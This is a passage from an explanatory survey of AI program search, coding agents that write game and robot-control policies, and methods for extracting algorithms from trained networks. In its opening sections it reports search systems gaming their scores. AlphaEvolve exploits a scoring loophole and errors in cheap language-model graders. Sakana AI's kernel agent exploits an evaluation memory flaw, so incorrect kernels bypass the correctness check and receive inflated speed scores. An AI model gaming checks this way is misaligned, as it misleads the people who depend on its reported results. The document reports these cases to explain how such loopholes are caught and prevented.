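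The corrected score uses only values that the graphs establish. Removing edges can't create triangles, so each graph also gives an upper limit on the smallest *t* for every lower *ρ*. Adding edges raises *t* by at most three times the increase in *ρ*, which gives a limit for every higher *ρ*. The scoring program takes the lowest of these limits at each *ρ*, so the result never falls below the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve's graphs approached the correct solution.

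The researchers had not told AlphaEvolve what problem it was working on, only that it should produce 100 lists of numbers. It found the loophole through selection by score alone, without any understanding of the task. The researchers noticed the loophole quickly because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a new record until somebody examined the graphs.

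In February 2025, Sakana AI published results that depended on such a loophole. It announced an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips in the CUDA programming system, and claimed that these kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times as fast, was about three times slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check and receive speed scores even if their answers were wrong.

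Repairing a loophole usually requires a person to notice a suspicious result. A test that the search doesn't use helps, because candidates haven't been selected for passing it. Peran and colleagues recommend publishing scoring functions so that others can rerun them, which would also let outsiders look for loopholes.

### Expert knowledge in the 67-problem study

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the study's 67 problems and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

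However, Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In the clearest example, the task was to choose as few points as possible from a *q* × *q* grid so that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points have all been chosen. (Lines wrap around the grid in a particular way.) Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found solutions that left out a number of points proportional to about *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that a known solution leaves out about *q*^1.5 points, which is far more for large *q*, but did not give the method. AlphaEvolve immediately found solutions that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known result.

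Expertise also mattered for interpreting scores. On another problem, which asks what happens as numbers grow towards infinity, AlphaEvolve appeared to beat a long-standing bound when the researchers scored its construction on numbers of around a billion. After analysing the construction, they concluded that the advantage came from these numbers being too small and would disappear as they grew.

A proof can sometimes replace further testing. For a related problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a general construction, which the researchers scored on many prime numbers. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a proof that covered infinitely many primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a machine-checked proof. In four dimensions the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

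### Cheap substitutes for expensive scores

Some tasks have a trustworthy score that is too expensive to obtain thousands of times, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. A common solution is to run a few real tests, train a predictor on the results and use it to screen candidates. *Janus* (2026) describes how this can mislead a search. The search moves towards programs with high predicted scores, which may be unlike any that the predictor learned from. The predictor's errors then grow, and the search favours programs whose scores it overestimates.

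Janus, the paper's system, evolves the predictors alongside the programs. The evolved predictors ranked promising candidates more accurately than the original predictors did. This could make searches possible where only a few real tests can be run. Those tests are still needed, because only a trustworthy result can show that a predictor is wrong.

### Capabilities with and without a usable score

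Peran and colleagues note that the successes of program search cluster in tasks with fast, reliable scores, such as packing, routing and scheduling. Other capabilities have scores of very different quality:

| Capability | Possible score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a few numbers | Correctness on every possible ordering, plus speed | Speed depends on the processor |
| Packing | Number of bins used | Depends on the test cases |
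| Playing a game | Points or wins | May depend on the opponents |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Agreement with human labels | Covers only the labelled photographs |
| Giving good advice | Ratings by people or by a language model | People are slow, and a search can exploit a model's mistakes |

A search can fail even with a usable score. For example, a program that recognises objects is easy to score using labelled photographs, but there may be no good program of manageable size.

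Advice and judgement are hard to score for a more basic reason. The quality of advice may depend on facts about a person's life that emerge years later, and experts often disagree about what would have been best. Agreement with a trained network can serve as the score instead when there are only a few possible outputs, such as the moves in a game. But two equally good pieces of advice may share few words, so comparing them takes the judgement that the score was supposed to replace.

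A language model can grade answers against a list of criteria. Chen, Song and colleagues point out in *DecoEvo* that once a system does well on a fixed list, the score doesn't reward it for improving on anything else. For example, advice could become clearer and more polite without becoming wiser. A system can also exploit the grader's errors. Georgiev and colleagues include unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

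Users also cannot rely on a language model to write an exact score, because a scoring function that runs without errors can still measure the wrong thing. Peran and colleagues describe a related test, in which models had to turn problems described in words into formal mathematics for a solver. The solver could run DeepSeek-V3.2's output 91.1% of the time, but the output stated the right problem only 0.5% of the time. For a version of Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Newer models may do better.

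For now, this excludes many of the abilities people value most in language models, such as advising a patient or judging whether an argument is fair. Better models would write better candidate programs for these tasks, but a search would still have no reliable way to choose among the programs. These tasks are also unlikely to have a specification that a proof could use, because a precise test for correct answers would itself provide a score.

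## Programs in place of trained networks in games and control

Games and control tasks are the most direct test of whether code can match a trained network, because they have built-in scores and trained networks already do many of them well. A policy is a rule that takes what a player or robot can observe and returns its next action. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights by trial and error to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

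A programmatic policy chooses actions with ordinary code instead of a trained network. To write one, a coding agent first tries the available actions and works out what the observations mean. It then writes a program, runs it for whole games, and looks through the recordings for the point where play went wrong. It changes the code to fix that failure and runs the program again. The finished program plays without the language model.

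The recordings give the coding agent much more information than a score, because it can find out exactly how its last program lost. FunSearch gave its language model only earlier programs, ordered from worse to better.

### Breakout, one failure at a time

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick broken. The game has two walls worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, wrote a program that reaches this maximum. Weng maintains software that runs games for AI research, and he wanted a way to test it without running a neural network each time.

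The agent located the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours on the screen. It then searched the game console's 128 bytes of memory for the bytes that stored their positions. Its first program calculated where the ball would land, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. The program scored 99 points, and 387 after a small change.

At 387 points, the program was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. The agent discovered this by watching the video; from the score alone, it might have kept trying to make the returns more accurate. It changed the program to hit the ball off-centre after a long time without a point, and the score rose to 507.

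The next problem was that the paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls. The agent made the program aim three steps ahead of such balls instead of six, and the score jumped to 839. The last 25 points took many failed attempts. Late in the game, the deliberate off-centre shots were pulling the paddle away from the ball, so the agent made the program reduce the offset as the ball came closer. It also corrected for a delay of one step between an action and the paddle's movement. Leaving out a few details, the final program is:

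```
if the ball is above the paddle and falling:
    target = landing point, counting bounces off the side walls
    if 1,024 steps have passed without a point:
        shift the target 12 pixels right, 12 left, 6 right or 6 left, in turn
        after the first wall, shrink this shift as the ball gets close
otherwise, if the ball is falling fast:
    target = where the ball will be in 3 steps
otherwise:
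    target = where the ball will be in 6 steps
move the paddle towards the target, unless it is within 3 pixels
```

This program scored 864 in all three of its test games. The agent later replaced the memory readings with colour detection on the screen image, and that version reached 864 after seven games. The seven games don't show how many it would take to learn Breakout from images alone, because this version reused a strategy the agent had already worked out from memory readings.

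### Simulated robots and the other Atari games

Weng also had Codex write a program to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The program moves each joint in a repeating wave and adjusts the gait when the robot tilts or turns. The first version averaged about 2,292 points, and tuning raised the average to 3,162.

The agent then added planning. At every step, the program tests dozens of small changes to the gait in a copy of the physics simulator, running each several steps ahead, and carries out the first action of the best plan. With this and more tuning, the average over five runs reached 6,006. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, averaged 11,837. Weng considers both results within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning.

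These two results are weaker evidence than the Breakout result that code can replace a network, because the programs can use a nearly perfect model of the robot's world as well as their observations, while a trained policy has only its observations. Without that model, the Ant program got about half its final score.

Weng also ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games without human guidance. Each game had six runs, three with access to the console's memory and three with access only to the screen. The agent was not allowed to train a neural network or read the games' source code. Weng compared the results with those of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method from 2017. In this table, a score of 1 equals that of a human player, and each figure is the median over the games.

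| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Programs, screen only, about 1 million steps | 0.32 |
| Programs, memory, about 1 million steps | 0.26 |
| Programs, screen only, 9.7 million steps | 0.81 |
| Programs, memory, 9.7 million steps | 0.59 |
| PPO, two implementations, 10 million steps | 0.88 and 0.92 |

At one million steps the programs were clearly ahead of PPO, but by ten million PPO had overtaken them. Results also varied widely between games, which the medians do not show. The programs did relatively well on Tennis, Skiing and Bowling, while PPO was much stronger on Video Pinball, Road Runner and Atlantis. Weng also reports a median of 1.18 for the best of six runs on each game, but selecting the best run favours the programs.

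A different kind of failure occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. One run reached 400 points with a fixed list of 86 short action sequences. The list is closer to a recording than to a policy, since it cannot recover if something unexpected happens.

All of these results are self-reported, and Codex wrote the experiment reports. Weng has published the programs and the commands for rerunning the main examples, so others can check the scores.

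### Sixteen tasks with the simulator's source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*. They gave Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each simulator, so it could read the exact rules of the task, including how the simulator calculates the reward. Codex could test its programs in up to 1,600 episodes (complete games or attempts) per task, but it was not allowed to train a neural network. During play, the finished program received the same observations as the networks it competed with.

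The 16 tasks came from four collections of four: battles in the video game StarCraft II, coordination between several simple agents, navigation on a grid, and control of a lunar lander or a walking robot. The researchers repeated the process three times. For each task they also trained one "model-free" network, which directly learns what actions lead to reward, and one "model-based" network, which also learns to predict what will happen next.

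The programs beat the model-free network on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85% of the time and the network won 95%. The model-based networks beat the programs on four tasks: the same marine battle, one of the coordination tasks and both walking tasks.

In another StarCraft battle, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots fight at close range. The model-free network won about 6% of these battles and the programs won all of them. Each unit runs its own copy of the program, and the main rules are short:

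- A Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 units if the Stalker has just fired. It moves away from all visible enemies, giving the closest ones the most weight. Otherwise it shoots.
- A Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers by distance, health and shields, then attacks the one that is closest and weakest.

The Zealots can't communicate, but they tend to attack the same Stalker because they all rank targets by the same rule. In the battle the researchers examined, the trained network's units spread their attacks and rarely retreated.

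The programs also needed far fewer steps in the simulator. This table gives the average number of steps before each method reached a target score:

| Task | Model-free network | Model-based network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Landing without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
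| Walking on two legs | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

The target for the first two tasks was an 80% success rate. For the other two, it was the worst final result among three model-free training runs, which is a fairly easy target. Walking had the smallest saving of all 16 tasks. The agent had to learn from repeated falls how fast the robot could move before its body got ahead of its supporting leg, and it adjusted thresholds in the code accordingly.

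The savings arise partly because the agent doesn't need rewards to discover the aim of the game. The standard StarCraft tasks reward a network for each bit of damage it does. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the final victory, the model-free network won no battles on any of the four maps. The programs still won every battle on three maps and 56% on the marine map.

### Learning from recordings without testing

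In a second set of experiments, the agent could read the simulator's code but not run it. Like the networks, it had only recordings of earlier attempts at the task. In this table, random play scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, though a good policy can score higher. The middle column gives the best average among six established methods.

| Tasks | Best other method | Programs |
|---|---|---|
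| Steering a point through a maze (Maze2D) | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze) | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Moving objects in a kitchen (Kitchen) | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running and hopping (MuJoCo locomotion) | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Using a robotic hand (Adroit) | 34.8 | 17.4 |

In Maze2D, the policy earns points for every step it spends in the goal area, so it must avoid sliding out again. One of the programs calculates a target velocity from the distance to the goal and accelerates in proportion to the difference from its current velocity. When the point it controls overshoots, the target velocity reverses direction and the program brakes. In recorded situations where the point was inside the goal area but moving away from the centre, the program braked 99.87% of the time, compared with only 29% for the recorded player. The agent could work out how to do this from the simulator's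 rules and the recorded movements, so it didn't need to imitate the player.

The program's behaviour is much harder to derive for running and hopping. Instead of writing rules, the agent often fitted a statistical model to the recordings. One program for HalfCheetah uses kernel regression, which predicts the right action from similar situations in the data. If *x* is the robot's current state and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are recorded states, each part of the action is

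a(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …

where *k* is large when two states are similar, and a standard procedure chooses the α values to fit the recorded actions. With only 10,000 recorded steps, this program scored 41.0, about the same as the recorded player's 40.9. With a hundred times as much data the programs barely improved, to 42.7, while the best network reached 49.1.

This is a program only in a formal sense. It contains thousands of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the robot will do. Proving something about it would be difficult for the same reason it is for a neural network. So a rule against neural networks doesn't guarantee the kind of code Tegmark and Omohundro want, since a coding agent can satisfy the rule by fitting a different opaque model.

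In running and hopping, two of the nine datasets account for about 70% of the gap between the programs and the best method. Both record everything a network did while it was still learning, so they mix good and bad actions. The programs scored 25.5 and 17.4 on these datasets, while the best networks scored 95.0 and 81.8. On the hopping and walking datasets that include expert play, the programs were within about four points of the best network. The main difficulty therefore seems to be deciding which recorded behaviour to imitate.

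Zhang and colleagues describe how this went wrong for one of these datasets. The agent chose a model that predicted the recorded actions in promising situations better than the alternative did. The resulting walker scored 3.72 out of 100 and moved backwards overall in at least 67 of its 100 test episodes. A small error can put a robot in a position that the recordings don't cover, where its next action is even worse. In the 16 earlier tasks, the agent would have seen the robot walk backwards and changed the program.

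The networks in this comparison were also trained without testing, so the losses are real. But the losses show the limits of writing a policy from recordings, and are weaker evidence about whether a good program for running exists. Zhang and colleagues' own walking programs, which the agent could test, scored 296 on level ground, compared with 209 for the model-free network.

### Whether the comparison is fair

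The most obvious objection is that the agent could read the simulator's source code, which the networks couldn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the 16 tasks without it. These are the average scores for each collection, as a percentage of wins or successes for StarCraft and the grid tasks, and as total reward for the other two:

| Tasks | Model-free network | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
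|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Coordination | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Grid navigation | 28.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Landing and walking | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

When the agent didn't have the source code, the programs still beat the model-free network on 15 of the 16 tasks. Access to the source code made more difference when the agent couldn't run tests. On one of the kitchen datasets, the score was 96 with the code and 41 without it. However, all of these benchmarks are public and widely used, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned a lot about them in training, and withholding the source code wouldn't remove that knowledge.

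The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. Among the model-free methods, DQN dates from 2013, PPO from 2017 and QMIX, used for StarCraft, from 2018. The methods that learn from recordings are mostly from 2019 to 2022. DQN is an especially weak baseline on the grid tasks because it receives only the current view, and some of the tasks require remembering things no longer visible. The programs can store earlier observations. The more recent model-based methods are a better test, and they beat the programs on three tasks that the 15-to-1 figure counts as wins for the programs.

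Counting simulator steps also leaves out most of the agent's work. A network starts with random weights and learns everything from those steps. The agent starts with what its language model learned from human text, which probably includes StarCraft tactics, and then processes about 0.5 million to 17 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. Step counts are a sensible measure when each step is slow or expensive, as with a real robot, but they don't measure the total computing each approach needs.

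*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) addresses some of these problems. It uses 13 tasks in which a controller influences a simulated flow, such as a falling liquid film or fluid sloshing in a tank. The coding agents could not read the simulator's code or any hidden information, and they had the same observations, rewards and number of simulations as the networks. The researchers compared the agents' results with the strongest available reinforcement-learning results for each task.

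The programs matched or beat the best network on 10 of the 13 tasks. Their controllers use standard engineering components, such as filters, delays and feedback rules. Equal access to the simulator makes this a fairer comparison than Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, although the agents still had the advantage of a language model's knowledge. The number of simulations was also fixed, which favours whichever method learns faster, so the networks might do better with more.

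### Text games against large language models

The networks so far were small, and each learned a single task. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) compares programs with large language models that play text games directly. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small Google model, write a Python program for each of 16 one-player games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the number-sliding game 2048.

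Their system keeps all versions of a program in a tree and repeatedly picks one to improve. It favours versions with high scores but still tries some that it has explored less. A program that makes an illegal move scores 0. Otherwise its score is 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the game's reward, between 0 and 1. A legal but useless program therefore gets 0.5, so the search first finds programs that follow the rules and then improves their play. The search averaged about 89 rounds per game.

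In Minesweeper, each number on the board counts the mines in the neighbouring squares. The model's program compares pairs of these clues. If one clue implies exactly one mine among squares A and B, and another implies exactly one among A, B and C, then C must be safe. When no square is certainly safe, the program picks the one with the lowest estimated risk.

| Player | Average reward over 16 games |
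|---|---|
| Programs | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning (GPT-5.2-High) | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs had a higher average score than GPT-5.2-High, but they scored higher in only three games, lower in five and the same in eight. Their average was higher because their wins were large, for example 1.000 against 0.429 on a peg-jumping puzzle, and four of their five losses were small. GPT-5.2-High's scores are also imprecise, because it played each game only five times to limit the cost. Overall, the programs seem about as good as GPT-5.2-High. The evidence is clearer that they far outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote them.

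The one large loss was on a task about choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, where the program scored 0.459 and GPT-5.2-High scored 1.000. Textbooks contain short algorithms for such problems, so the search probably missed a good program.

Lou and colleagues didn't try to write complete programs for two-player games, which they consider much harder. A good player has to anticipate the opponent's moves, which often means searching through possible continuations during the game. A program that does this would need an accurate model of the game as well as a strategy.

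For these games, they instead used a program to check whether each move was legal and let the language model choose the moves. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. The checking programs made no mistakes in tests on 145 games, including chess. Code can therefore handle the rules of a game even when a network still chooses the moves.

### Games where a parser finds the objects

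In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small language model can write Atari policies. The model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a policy as a program and revises it after each of 20 games. The program receives a list of the objects on screen, with their types, positions, sizes and speeds, instead of the image itself. Existing software called OCAtari makes this list from each image.

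In Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and scored −8. The record of the game showed the paddle arriving late, so the model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps later and made the paddle follow that target more closely. The next program scored +18 out of a possible 21.

The programs did better than PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps, but worse on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. This comparison uses the best single playthrough from each run, so it may overstate how well a policy plays on average. Revising a program often made it worse, and 72% of playthroughs scored below the best earlier one from the same run. The system therefore has to keep a copy of its best program.

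Ahmed and colleagues also built controllers for simulated robots, using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model writes a list of useful quantities, such as the body's tilt or a wave that repeats with each stride. A separate search then tries random changes to the numbers that set how strongly each quantity affects each joint. On nine of ten tasks, the resulting controllers beat two earlier systems in which a language model writes a simulator and plans with it.

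Some of the high scores, however, have little to do with movement. Four of the robots receive points just for not falling over. The human-shaped robot scored 473 but ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point, and the hopping robot moved only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah, which gets no such points, ran 213 metres, but its score of 3,959 is only a third of what Weng reports for a program that plans ahead with a simulator. The study can't show that these controllers are competitive with networks trained in the simulator, because it didn't compare the two.

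### When the task changes

A program that plays well can depend on small details of its task. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the input area of their grid programs from 7×7 squares to 5×5, success on the key-and-door task fell from 100% to 0% because the program was reading its input in the wrong format. The agent revised the code once, without running any tests, and success returned to 100%.

The StarCraft programs were harder to repair. When the researchers reduced how far each marine could see, the programs' win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and to 2% after a revision. A network trained with the shorter range won 95% of its battles. The agent also adapted the marine program to other army sizes without testing. The adapted program won 94% of battles with ten marines against eleven, 14% with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. The programs depended on a particular combination of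 distances and thresholds, and reading the code was not enough to work out the right new values.

Ahmed and colleagues found that a program can sometimes be adapted to new conditions by changing only its constants. They wrote programs to play Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, then altered the game's physics in eight ways. All the programs still worked unmodified under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps. Refitting the constants helped in most of the other cases, but not when gravity pulled upwards, because the program then needed different rules.

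### What the wins and losses have in common

The clearest successes are on tasks where a few meaningful quantities determine what to do. The StarCraft programs receive distances and health directly, the grid programs receive symbols, and the Atari programs either receive a list of objects or find them by colour. None of these tasks requires recognising varied objects in photographs.

Good play on these tasks also divides into rules that an agent can fix one at a time. For example, correcting the paddle's response to fast balls did not undo the rule for breaking loops. But in a hopping robot or a robotic hand, every joint affects the balance or grip of the whole, so a change that fixes one movement can spoil another. Networks did best against programs on these robotic tasks, and the agents turned to fitted models or planning with a simulator.

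Being able to test programs also matters. In most of the wins, the agent could run its program and see how it failed. It managed without tests in the maze and kitchen tasks, but there it could work out a strategy from the rules. It did badly when it could neither test its programs nor work out the right behaviour.

A failure in these studies doesn't prove that no good program exists, because nobody can search all Python programs. Earlier work on programmatic policies often used small, specially designed languages instead. Ahmed and colleagues describe several examples, including PIRL, a 2018 system that trains a network first and uses it to guide the search for a program. If such a language is small enough, a computer can check every program up to a given length. A failed search then proves that the language has no good program up to that length. Ullrich and Hack's exhaustive search proved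 in this way that their four-number sort had no shorter version. But the best policy may need something that the language can't express, such as a map of places already seen.

The successes are firmer evidence, since one good program shows that a task can be done in code. For many games and some control tasks, code can match or beat a network that learned the task from scratch and had no other knowledge. Except in the text games, where the opponents were large language models, these studies did not test code against networks whose performance depends on broad knowledge of the world.

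## Extracting algorithms from the weights of trained networks

The coding agents in the last section wrote their programs from scratch, with trained networks used only for comparison. Extraction, the second of Tegmark and Omohundro's two routes, instead gets the program from a trained network's weights, so in principle nobody has to know beforehand how to do the task.

### How MIPS gets from weights to Python

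MIPS, the system that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, does the whole job automatically for very small networks. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. If *x_i* is the input at step *i*, *h_i* the hidden state and *y_i* the output, then

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

where *f* and *g* are small neural networks. A program with a loop has the same shape. The hidden state corresponds to the program's variables, *f* to the body of the loop and *g* to the line that produces the output. MIPS therefore has to work out what the variables are and which formulas *f* and *g* compute. It does so in four steps:

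1. **Train the smallest network that works.** MIPS tries larger and larger networks, training five of each size, until one gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples. It then searches for the smallest size that still manages this.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, stretching or rotating the hidden state changes nothing if the rest of the network undoes the change. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a standard, simpler form, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
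3. **Find the discrete values.** MIPS records the hidden states over many inputs. If they form 2^b tight clusters, it treats them as *b* bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. Suppose the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states encode 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.
4. **Fit formulas.** With discrete states, *f* and *g* become lookup tables. MIPS looks for a short formula that reproduces each table and inserts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

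For binary addition, the smallest network has a hidden state of just two numbers. At each step it receives one digit from each of the two numbers being added, *c* and *d*. Nothing in the four clusters of hidden states described earlier reveals which one stands for which pair of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Under that labelling, bit *a* is the output digit and bit *b* is the carry, and the lookup table reduces to this:

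| Number of ones among b, c and d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The new *a* is 1 when the number of ones is odd, and the new *b* is 1 when there is more than one of them. Slightly tidied, the program is:

```
a = 0, b = 0
for each pair of digits c, d:
    new_a = b xor c xor d
    new_b = (b + c + d > 1)
    a = new_a, b = new_b
    output a
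```

This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard circuit design for addition, and MIPS found it without learning from human code. The researchers' Dafny proof of this program covers ten-digit inputs and uses annotations they wrote by hand.

Trying every labelling works only for tiny states. Three bits have 40,320 labellings, and four bits have about 21 trillion.

### 32 tasks out of 62

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two short lists of numbers into another list, such as adding up the last three numbers or finding the largest so far. MIPS solved 32, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 by writing code directly. Both solved 19, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

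The conditions were far from equal. GPT-4 Turbo was given two lists of ten elements, an input and an output, and had three attempts to guess the rule, while each MIPS network trained on at least 40 million examples. The researchers had also removed every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They say that a benchmark of this kind can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model, only that it solves some tasks where the model fails. The finding also dates from January 2024, and the coding agents that now write and debug whole game-playing programs would be a much harder comparison.

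MIPS failed to extract programs for some tasks that the networks had learned. It extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and one for running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. In some networks, the hidden states are slightly noisy, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong and no simple formula fits. Other networks store a continuous quantity, so there are no discrete states to find. This happened when the task was to report the most frequent number.

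A correct program extracted from a network can still be odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result. Simplification can make a program much easier to follow. Before simplification, the program for the sum of the last five numbers has five variables that each mix several of the others with constants such as 190 and 480. After simplification, it keeps the five numbers in five variables and adds them up.

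Michaud and colleagues listed transformers, continuous quantities and larger networks as next steps. Researchers have since made progress on each, but no single method handles all three.

### A transformer designed for extraction

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in its input, and every component adds its output to that list. Different pieces of information overlap in the list, so a single number usually has no meaning of its own. This makes the fourth step of MIPS very difficult, because there are no separate variables to fit formulas to.

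Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid the problem by changing the network. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested StarCraft programs.) Their Discrete Transformer obeys four restrictions:

- Each component stores its result as a new, separate number instead of adding it to a shared list.
- Each component takes only a few of these numbers as inputs, normally two.
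- Attention, the operation that moves information between positions, may only copy one value from one position. In an ordinary transformer it blends values from many.
- All other calculation happens in tiny networks that turn their few inputs into one output.

Ordinary training can't make discrete choices, such as which value to copy, because there is nothing halfway between one option and another. The Discrete Transformer therefore starts with mixtures of the options. During training, a setting called the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually turns each mixture into a single choice.

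Extraction then takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes. The system tests whether each attention unit always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each tiny network, it runs PySR, a program that evolves formulas to fit data. It then works backwards from the output, substituting each piece of code into the next.

One task is to output 1 if the current bit *x* differs from the previous bit *y*, and 0 otherwise. The attention units learned to copy *y* from one position back, and PySR described the tiny network. Together they give

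v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying this out and rounding the coefficients gives x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for bits. The rounding is an extra step, in which someone has to decide that a coefficient of about 0.99 in the formula extracted from the network should be 1.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs scored 100% on 20. MIPS did so on 21, according to the figures that Zhang and colleagues give for it. These are the four tasks where the Discrete Transformer fell short:

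| Task | Accuracy of extracted program | Did MIPS solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% | Yes |
| Checking for balanced brackets | 98% | No |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 67% | No |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | No |

The new method also produced accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and a damped oscillation, which MIPS cannot handle. But it missed the exact adder that MIPS had found. Its result of 20 out of 24 is not comparable with the 32 out of 62 for MIPS, because the researchers left out tasks whose rules PySR can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

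The researchers compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS but not with an unrestricted transformer, so they don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost to the restrictions. Their other tests show where the restrictions start to matter. One task is to determine whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, which depends on all three at once. The network failed at this with two inputs per component, with an error of 0.47 when always answering one half would give 0.5, but succeeded with three. With four inputs, the formulas for two other tasks were less accurate than with two inputs. To average all the values so far, the researchers also had to bring back attention that blends values.

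They expect that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Their main tests used ten-element lists and networks with one or two layers.

A user can also sometimes get a particular kind of program by restricting the network so that it can't learn the alternatives. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned the formula y + max(0, x − y). When the researchers removed the tiny networks, it learned to copy the larger value with attention instead.

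### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Existing transformers are unlikely to be retrained under such restrictions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, trained in the normal way. RASP is a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do, such as selecting positions and combining the values found there.

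The method first rewrites the whole network as a RASP program, which is exact except that a simpler step replaces one normalising step. This program is useless to a reader because it contains a line for every path that information can take. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer became 56 lines and a network with four layers became 16,201,616. The method then deletes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations where it can. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which work out how often each character occurs and pick the most common.

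Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 elements and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Whether a network still worked on the longer inputs largely determined whether extraction succeeded:

| Type of task | Works on longer inputs | Networks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
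| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Their explanation is that a network that handles longer inputs has learned a general rule, while the others rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program can express. If so, some failures occur because there is no short program to extract, and better tools would not prevent them. The method also failed on five networks in the table that did generalise, so it misses some programs that probably exist.

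Success here means that the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. That is enough to identify the rule the network has learned, but it is a low standard for replacing the network, since the program could still give a different answer on one input in ten.

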